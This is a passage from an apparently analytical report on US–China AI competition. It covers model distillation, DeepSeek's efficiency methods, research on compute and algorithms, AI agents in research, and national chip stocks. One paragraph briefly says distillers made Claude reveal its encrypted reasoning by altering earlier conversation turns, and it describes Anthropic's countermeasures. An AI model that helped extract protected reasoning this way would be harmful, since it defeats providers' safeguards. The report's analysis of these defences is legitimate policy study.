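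It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to China's progress than whether it happened. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and points to the original methods that Chinese labs have published. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges also look small beside the 800,000 examples it used for R1, although Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models. Chinese labs trained their own base models on trillions of tokens, so calling distillation "the core" of their strategy seems too strong. It may still account for much of their recent improvement in coding and agent work, where Anthropic says the requests were concentrated.

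### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In June 2026, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). So far, AI companies have done most of the work of preventing it.

Business customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, but some distillers found they could make the model reveal it by altering earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change that blocks this for accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several recent models, and for all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Claude Fable also passes requests that look like distillation to a weaker model and informs the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

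Anthropic said its measures had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The company admitted that the measures cost it revenue and could disrupt honest customers. It also asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model. Customers can still see Claude's final answers, so a lab can keep learning from them.

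There are early signs that the measures hurt Chinese labs. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and expected the new limits on rented chips to push the release into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a single anonymous account, and the two restrictions came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, a new design that lets it perform like models three or four times its size.

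### Will labs keep sharing?

American labs have been publishing less for years. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. In the earlier worked example, a six-month delay adds less than three months to a follower's lag. Permanent secrecy could add more, but OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about o1's training and DeepSeek still matched it in four months.

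Chinese labs have also begun to withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has offered the larger Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only through its own services. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, did the same with GLM-5-Turbo in 2026. The labs have a commercial reason to do this, because a company earns little from a model that any cloud provider can download and sell more cheaply. Both companies still release other strong models openly, and Jin and colleagues describe Z.ai and Moonshot as becoming more open over time.

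Government policy could reduce the flow further. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports, which it does not identify, that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. However, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A US House bill introduced in October would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Either measure would make it harder for Americans to learn from Chinese work, though Chinese labs could still read American papers.

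Chinese labs would also lose if they stopped publishing, because they use each other's research. Moonshot adopted latent attention and Z.ai adopted sparse attention from DeepSeek's papers, which saved both labs some of the compute they would have needed to develop their own methods.

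## Whether better algorithms can replace computing power

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it later built R1, on 2,048 H800 chips. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, such as GPT-4o, and people who think algorithms can replace chips often cite it as evidence.

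### How DeepSeek's models save compute

V3 saves most of its computation with a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most layers of V3 instead contain 257 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well the token matches each of the other 256 and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those eight outputs in proportion to their scores. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

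DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each training token. At six operations per parameter, that takes about 220 billion operations, and attention brings the total to 250 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1, Meta's dense model with 405 billion parameters. The comparison overstates the gain from mixture of experts, because the two models also differ in their data and training. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed other research and put the gain at about twofold. The design also doesn't save memory for the weights, since a company that serves V3 has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded.

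Latent attention saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 needs 516. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The chip rereads this record for every new token, so a smaller record allows faster replies and leaves room for more users.

DeepSeek added sparse attention in 2025. With ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small "indexer" that scores every earlier token and passes only the 2,048 with the highest scores to the full attention calculation. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, the model applies full attention to about one earlier token in 62. The indexer still has to process all of them, but scoring each one takes little computation. According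 to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the next generation also compresses the stored record of earlier tokens along the length of the text. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for that record.

The last big saving comes from using less precise numbers. Developers commonly train language models with 16-bit numbers, but V3 does most of its multiplications with 8-bit ones. In theory, this doubles the speed, and it halves the memory needed for the weights. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so DeepSeek gives each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and keeps sensitive parts, such as the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

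Some of these savings may reduce a model's ability. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) links sparse attention to the recent performance of open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by about six months. The gap began to widen around when their developers switched to sparse attention, but this timing is weak evidence that sparse attention is the cause. DeepSeek found similar scores when it gave a sparse model and its dense predecessor the same final training. It also reported in December 2025 that the gap was widening, while by its own account most open models still used ordinary attention.

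DeepSeek also attributed the gap to open-model developers spending too little compute on training after pre-training. This later training took about 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. For V3.2, DeepSeek raised it to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek's remedy therefore included more compute as well as a better method.

### Richer labs can use the same methods

DeepSeek published these methods and released much of the code, so a lab with ten times as many chips can use them too. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Kyle Chan writes that American labs and chipmakers are also moving to very short, low-precision number formats, though he thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

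Some of DeepSeek's other work mainly helps owners of restricted chips. The H800's links to other chips are slower than the H100's, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and arranged the training so that chips could calculate while data was moving. Up to 20 of each chip's processing units still had to handle communication instead of training. A lab with H100s has less need for these techniques, and they recover only part of the performance that the H800 lost because of export controls.

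Better hardware can also make the same method more valuable. In a mixture of experts, chips must send each token to its experts and collect the results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues, who include DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, calculated how much this limits V3's speed. On a network like DeepSeek's, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for one user. With the same model and method, the limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second. Real systems are slower than either figure.

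V4 also stores most of its expert weights as four-bit numbers, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic on existing chips. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do this arithmetic a third more efficiently. Labs that can buy the newest chips would get that benefit first.

DeepSeek has used both its efficiency gains and more compute to train larger models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. Grok 4 took about fifty times as much compute as V4-Pro. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, a fiftyfold gap would mean a lag of 19 months, but DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by only three to six months on reasoning tests.

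This is some of the best evidence that a lab can make up for a shortage of chips, but there are other explanations. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the best American models may have needed much less compute. DeepSeek may also have gained from distillation, and reasoning tests measure only part of what a model can do. In the same report, DeepSeek says V4-Pro still trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in general knowledge.

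### How much compute explains across 809 models

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate compute from methods statistically. To their 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, they fitted this equation, in which y is the MMLU-Pro score and C the training compute:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures the effect of methods that spread to everyone, the developer term measures what one company does better than others, and the remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising ten to that power gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For example, the last period's term is 0.69, and 10^(0.69 / 0.79) is about 7.5, the researchers' estimate of shared progress.

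One study found that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Its clearest example compares the best model of the study's first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of its last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which added 2.9. Shared methods added 0.7 and the developer's own methods added 0.3. But GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's, which subtracted 1.3.

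Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match the results of the two most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After accounting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of its developer's range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

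A 61-fold difference is more than enough to cancel a tenfold shortage of chips, but it mostly concerns small models. Microsoft also trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and its total excludes the compute behind OpenAI's models. Despite its reputation, DeepSeek came out only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. The margins of error for DeepSeek and OpenAI are too wide to tell which is more efficient.

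The frontier result also depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest run Epoch AI lists. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1.

Compute also seems to help less among large models. For the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that lower rate, the 5,000-fold increase would explain about two-thirds of the improvement, or about half with both corrections. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates and still found that compute contributed most at the frontier. Compute's rank as the largest contributor there looks more reliable than the 80–90% figure.

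The data also end in March 2025. They leave out reasoning models such as o1 because the researchers had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had found, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, although it remained the largest factor. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models.

The researchers relied mainly on one benchmark. When they used a set of hard mathematics problems instead, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread between models from the same developer from 41-fold to 186-fold. A lab short of chips can apparently gain more by concentrating on one subject than by trying to improve at everything.

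### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In Mertens and colleagues' equation, an improvement in methods is worth the same multiple of compute in every model. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with their own training runs. They started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

The researchers first took a small modern transformer, swapped out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways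 of splitting text into tokens, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about eightfold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023, gives a 352-fold gain. The corrected advice on dividing compute between model size and text multiplies that gain by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. All the other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

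The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The researchers therefore extended their curves by a factor of about 65,000 to reach 2023, and the largest runs since then have used tens of thousands of times more compute than that. Over such a distance, small errors in the slopes greatly change the result. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two changes account for most of the progress in all of these cases, so that finding is more certain than the total.

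It is also unclear whether newer methods behave the same way. In these experiments, most improvements to transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The researchers did not test mixture of experts themselves and left out reinforcement learning. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also assumed that the rate is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to check.

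### What scale-dependence does to a chip gap

Suppose a lab trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, its rival trains with 10²⁶, and both adopt a method that makes the smaller run four times as efficient. The table shows three possible effects of the method on the larger run.

| Saving as compute (C) grows | Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁶ FLOP | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4 times | 4 times | 10 times |
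| Grows as C^0.2 | 4 times | 6.3 times | 15.8 times |
| Shrinks as C^−0.2 | 4 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |

In the second row, effective compute is proportional to C × C^0.2, or C^1.2, so a tenfold gap in compute becomes a 15.8-fold gap in effective compute. Both labs have improved, but the one with more compute has improved more. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and transformers imply an exponent nearer 0.4 than 0.2, which would turn a tenfold gap into a gap of about 24-fold.

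These gaps are measured in units of the old method's compute. Now that every lab uses transformers, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips still needs only ten times as many to match it. The new method widens the difference between their models but adds little to the time the smaller lab needs to catch up, because each chip that lab adds also improves its model more than it would have with the old method.

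In the earlier worked example, a tenfold compute gap meant a lag of 11 months when both sides quadrupled their compute every year. An exponent of 0.2 raises that lag to 12 months. If the poorer lab could get no more chips, the same exponent would raise the lag from 25 months to 30, because the lab's runs would never become large enough to get the bigger gains. Scale-dependent methods therefore lengthen the lag most when the poorer lab's compute has stopped growing.

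Only slight evidence supports the table's last row, the hopeful case for a country short of chips. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of smaller models tended to be more efficient, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Which methods help the poorer lab more

Epoch AI judged ways to save compute by whether they help labs with few chips much more than labs with many. The gap between such labs is large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI applied the test to three strategies: inventing better methods, copying richer labs' methods, and learning from richer labs' models.

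A poorer lab could get ahead only by inventing new methods. Its researchers may take risks that a rival with a far more expensive training run would avoid. But richer labs can outbid it for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO show that a poorer lab can also invent important methods, but it would have to do so faster than its rivals to close the gap.

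Copying a method saves a lab the research needed to find out what works. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. But a lab that copies a method must still train its own model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

Distillation comes closest to showing that better algorithms can replace computing power. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on R1's answers, the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where guessing would give 25%. Distillation therefore seems to transfer skill at a particular kind of problem more easily than broad knowledge.

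Epoch AI concluded that poorer labs probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, although it said another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. Its estimates are based on a few examples and some guesses. Still, the test exposes a weakness in the common argument from DeepSeek's success. A cheap training run shows that the method is efficient, but it is weak evidence about the competition unless richer labs cannot or will not use the same method.

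### Last year's ability and this year's frontier

A lab with few chips can match an older model without any advantage over other labs, just by waiting for methods to improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model in about 15 months without buying more chips. It will still be behind if the leader has built a better model by then.

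DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, shows how much computing power better algorithms can replace. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3's in 2024. Before its final training, it already beat the corresponding version of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek says the finished model reasons about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released months earlier. It does worse than the larger V4-Pro on tests of knowledge and harder agent tasks.

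Claims of very large savings need checking, because a small model can get much of its ability from a larger one. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a low score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers. The comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. Minitron's compute figure appears to cover only the retraining, so a lab starting from scratch would have needed far more.

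Using less computing power to train a model can also mean using more to answer questions. V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks only when it has a larger "thinking budget", meaning it writes more tokens before answering. This takes little extra computing power for one difficult question, but a company with millions of users would need many more chips to serve them all this way.

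## How much computing power it takes to find new ideas

Finding a method that saves compute also takes compute, because researchers have to train models to learn which ideas work. If the search takes many chips, a country short of them will fall behind in finding new ideas too and depend on what it can copy. If the search takes few, export controls can limit the size of Chinese models without slowing Chinese research on new methods very much.

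### Final runs and the experiments behind them

The $5.6 million that people quote for DeepSeek-V3 is the price of one finished run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training took 2.664 million of the run's 2.788 million chip-hours and lasted less than two months. The 2,048 chips it used could supply about 18 million chip-hours in a year, so the run took less than a sixth of that. DeepSeek has not disclosed the cost of its earlier experiments. If the run made up the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu estimated for final runs at OpenAI and MiniMax, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total.

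Epoch AI based its estimates for OpenAI on press reports of documents the company shared with investors in September 2024. The reports put that year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference, plus research compute that Epoch AI assumed to be $2 billion. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of each released model. GPT-4.5 was probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At middle values, this would have cost about $390 million, most of the roughly $500 million spent on final training runs.

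Final training runs can use less compute even while a lab's spending on research compute rises. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese developers spend far less on the search for new ideas. MiniMax's research compute cost $141 million over a year and Z.ai's $216 million. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either company on final training runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The figures cover different periods and have wide margins of error, but the spending gap appears larger for experiments than for finished models.

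### What 36 innovations cost to develop

OpenAI's spending does not show how much of this experimentation a lab needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. They include the transformer, latent attention, ways of removing duplicate text, and ways of dividing a model among many chips.

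Barnett took the paper that introduced each innovation, estimated the FLOP for every model in its experiments and added up the estimates. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek later used to train V3. DeepSeek's work on latent attention took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of V3's training. At V3's cost per operation, that is around $250,000.

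Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One method of splitting up a model used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s because its inventors tested it across a large cluster.

Among the other 27, FLOP per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Cheaper chips account for only part of this, since computation per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year.

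Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough chips for it.

However, the half of the innovations that could still be found under the cap are mostly the older ones. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, about thirty times GPT-2's training compute. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs training runs will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cluster like DeepSeek's, with 2,048 chips running at 25% of their peak speed, would need about three weeks to do that much computation. It could complete 16 such projects a year,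 which would yield one or two innovations if one in ten succeeded. A lab with tens of thousands of chips could spare this much compute, but a smaller one would have little room for mistakes.

### Why the true cost may be higher

Barnett's figures cover only the experiments in the published papers. They leave out failed ideas, the earlier work each paper built on, and everything OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret. He calls them a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but researchers might have needed less, because people with fewer chips would waste less.

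They also leave out most tests at large scale. The first paper on a method often tests it only on small models, so someone else has to find out whether it works in much larger runs. Moonshot had to do this with Muon, which became unstable in large training runs. A method whose gains depend on scale may also look unimpressive in a small experiment but be very valuable at the frontier. Epoch AI cites the need to test whether methods scale as one reason experiments use so much of a lab's compute.

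*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that past methods may favour large runs because labs, whose compute was growing every year, were looking for methods that did. A lab with a fixed number of chips could neither test nor use such methods, so it would look for ones that work well in small runs, as university groups already do. Chip controls would then change the kind of ideas Chinese labs find more than the number. Such ideas would help them build cheap models but not match the largest American ones.

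### Can more researchers replace missing chips?

A lab short of chips might hire more people, who could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each. Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If K is research compute and L is research labour, the research effort F is:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

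Here γ is the weight given to compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. The table gives both inputs equal weight and starts with one unit of each.

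| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to make up for having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | No number is enough |
| 0 | No change | No number is enough |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If labs minimise their costs, σ can be inferred from how much they shift from people to chips as the relative price changes. Their estimate of 2.58 would make the two inputs strong substitutes.

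Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because labs may need larger experiments as their models grow. They replaced research compute with the number of experiments near frontier size that it could pay for:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for tests that are smaller than a full-size run. If a lab can extrapolate reliably from a run a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. In theory it can't be negative, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the lab also runs more experiments.

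The versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. The price of a single operation fell while labs shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if compute could replace people. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose, even relative to wages. Labs that spend a growing share of their money on something whose price is rising probably can't do without it.

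Neither estimate is solid. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no actual data series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, even though the estimate depends on how that number changed. In the first version, the elasticity falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

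Even in the second version, a lab with a tenth of its rival's research compute can run just as many experiments near the size of its own models if it also trains those models with a tenth of the compute. The ratio in the formula is then the same for both labs. But the smaller lab cannot test methods for models much larger than any it can train.

### When chips can do the research

Until recently, buying more chips did not give a lab more researchers. AI agents now do part of the work, and they run on chips. Whitfill and Wu write the research labour of a lab with fully capable AI researchers as:

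L = H + (A × K_inf) / c

H is the amount of human labour, K_inf the compute for running AI models, A the efficiency of the algorithms, and c the compute that one AI researcher needs. If agents did nearly all the research, a lab with ten times the chips could run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many AI researchers to plan them. Its research effort would be ten times as large whatever the elasticity, so it would find more new ideas, though perhaps not ten times as many because parallel projects overlap.

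American labs already use agents on a large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the second *Research acceleration* post, in November, the median was $2,400. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Over a year of 250 working days, one researcher's use at that rate would cost about as much as the final run of DeepSeek-V3.

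In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that required writing code to serve models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of complementary tasks, so those that only people can do hold back the rest. Better technology gets more AI labour out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A lab with weaker agents would therefore get less AI labour from each chip and need people for more of the work.

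OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model. In the training work it analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models then fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers apparently had other experiments waiting for chips, which fits OpenAI's view.

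### How strong the link is so far

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, 15% more research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which raises the score by about one point. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

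Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at no more than about 9% per point. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, but they also expect the gain per point to rise. A chip lead can start to produce an idea lead well below the threshold, once agents are useful enough that running more of them finds more methods.

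In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, though they think labs probably still spend much less on running agents than on staff or experiments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

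Cunningham and colleagues point to an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. If research in general works like this, a lab with few chips can get most of the improvements that agents can find, and a rival with ten times as many chips would gain little from the extra ones. But the result for agents comes from a single run, and the progress of stronger agents may level off later.

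### What would still spread

A method that an agent discovers is as easy to copy as one that a person discovers. Rivals could still learn from papers, open weights and released products, and their own agents could help them reproduce what they learn. Chinese labs could also run open-weight agents or train their own on the outputs of American agents.

Copying would not give Chinese labs the chips to run as many agents as American labs, or the results of the American agents' experiments. Unlike human researchers, agents also do not change employers and take what they know with them. If American labs kept their best models for internal use, Chinese labs could neither rent those models nor distil them. Epoch AI warns that because frontier labs can run more of the best AI researchers, the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

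The earlier worked example shows roughly how much depends on whether methods keep spreading. With a tenfold chip gap and a six-month delay, the leader had 17 times the follower's effective compute, and the follower was 14 months behind. Suppose automated research makes algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and methods still spread after six months. The gap in effective compute rises to 32 times, but the lag falls to 11 months because the follower also gets the faster progress. If methods stop spreading and the follower's own algorithms still improve only threefold a year, a tenfold gap in effective compute grows to 111-fold in two years, and the corresponding lag grows from 11 months to 23.

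## How much computing power each country has and can make

The worked examples above assumed that the leader has ten times the follower's compute, but estimates of the real ratio between the United States and China are somewhat lower. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

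### How researchers count chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so researchers infer the totals from other records. To estimate sales, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's and AMD's revenue among the types of chip each company sells and works out how many of each it sold. These estimates exceed the compute in use, because a chipmaker records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until months later.

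Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then assigns the chips to companies, using disclosures and press reports of large purchases. It counts a chip as Chinese if a Chinese company owns it, wherever the chip is, and leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total.

The 72% and 10% shares come from a different method, based on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the world's supply crosses a border on its way to a data centre. Epoch AI adds China's own production to the trade figures. This method tracks where chips go, so chips in a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership.

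Researchers can also count data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public information on more than 500 large systems and put the American share of their performance at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. But Chinese companies disclose little about their systems, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such Chinese totals as lower bounds because they cover only the systems that researchers could verify.

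### ChinaTalk's two estimates

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total computing power available to Chinese companies, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| How Chinese companies got the chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
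| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI then counted worldwide, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 10%. Most of the difference comes from rented chips. Without them, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total.

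In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated the same stock from demand. It added up the work that Chinese AI does, such as answering chatbot users, recommending videos and analysing surveillance footage, and concluded that this would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so it divided by 55% to get 431,000. It added 128,000 for training, then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment:

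(431,000 + 128,000) / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The two methods agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because the demand estimate depends mostly on the 20% figure, which is an informed guess. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

Chinese officials measure computing power in petaflops, where one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. A government speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's first article put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 has a peak speed of about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers. The official figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, or about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

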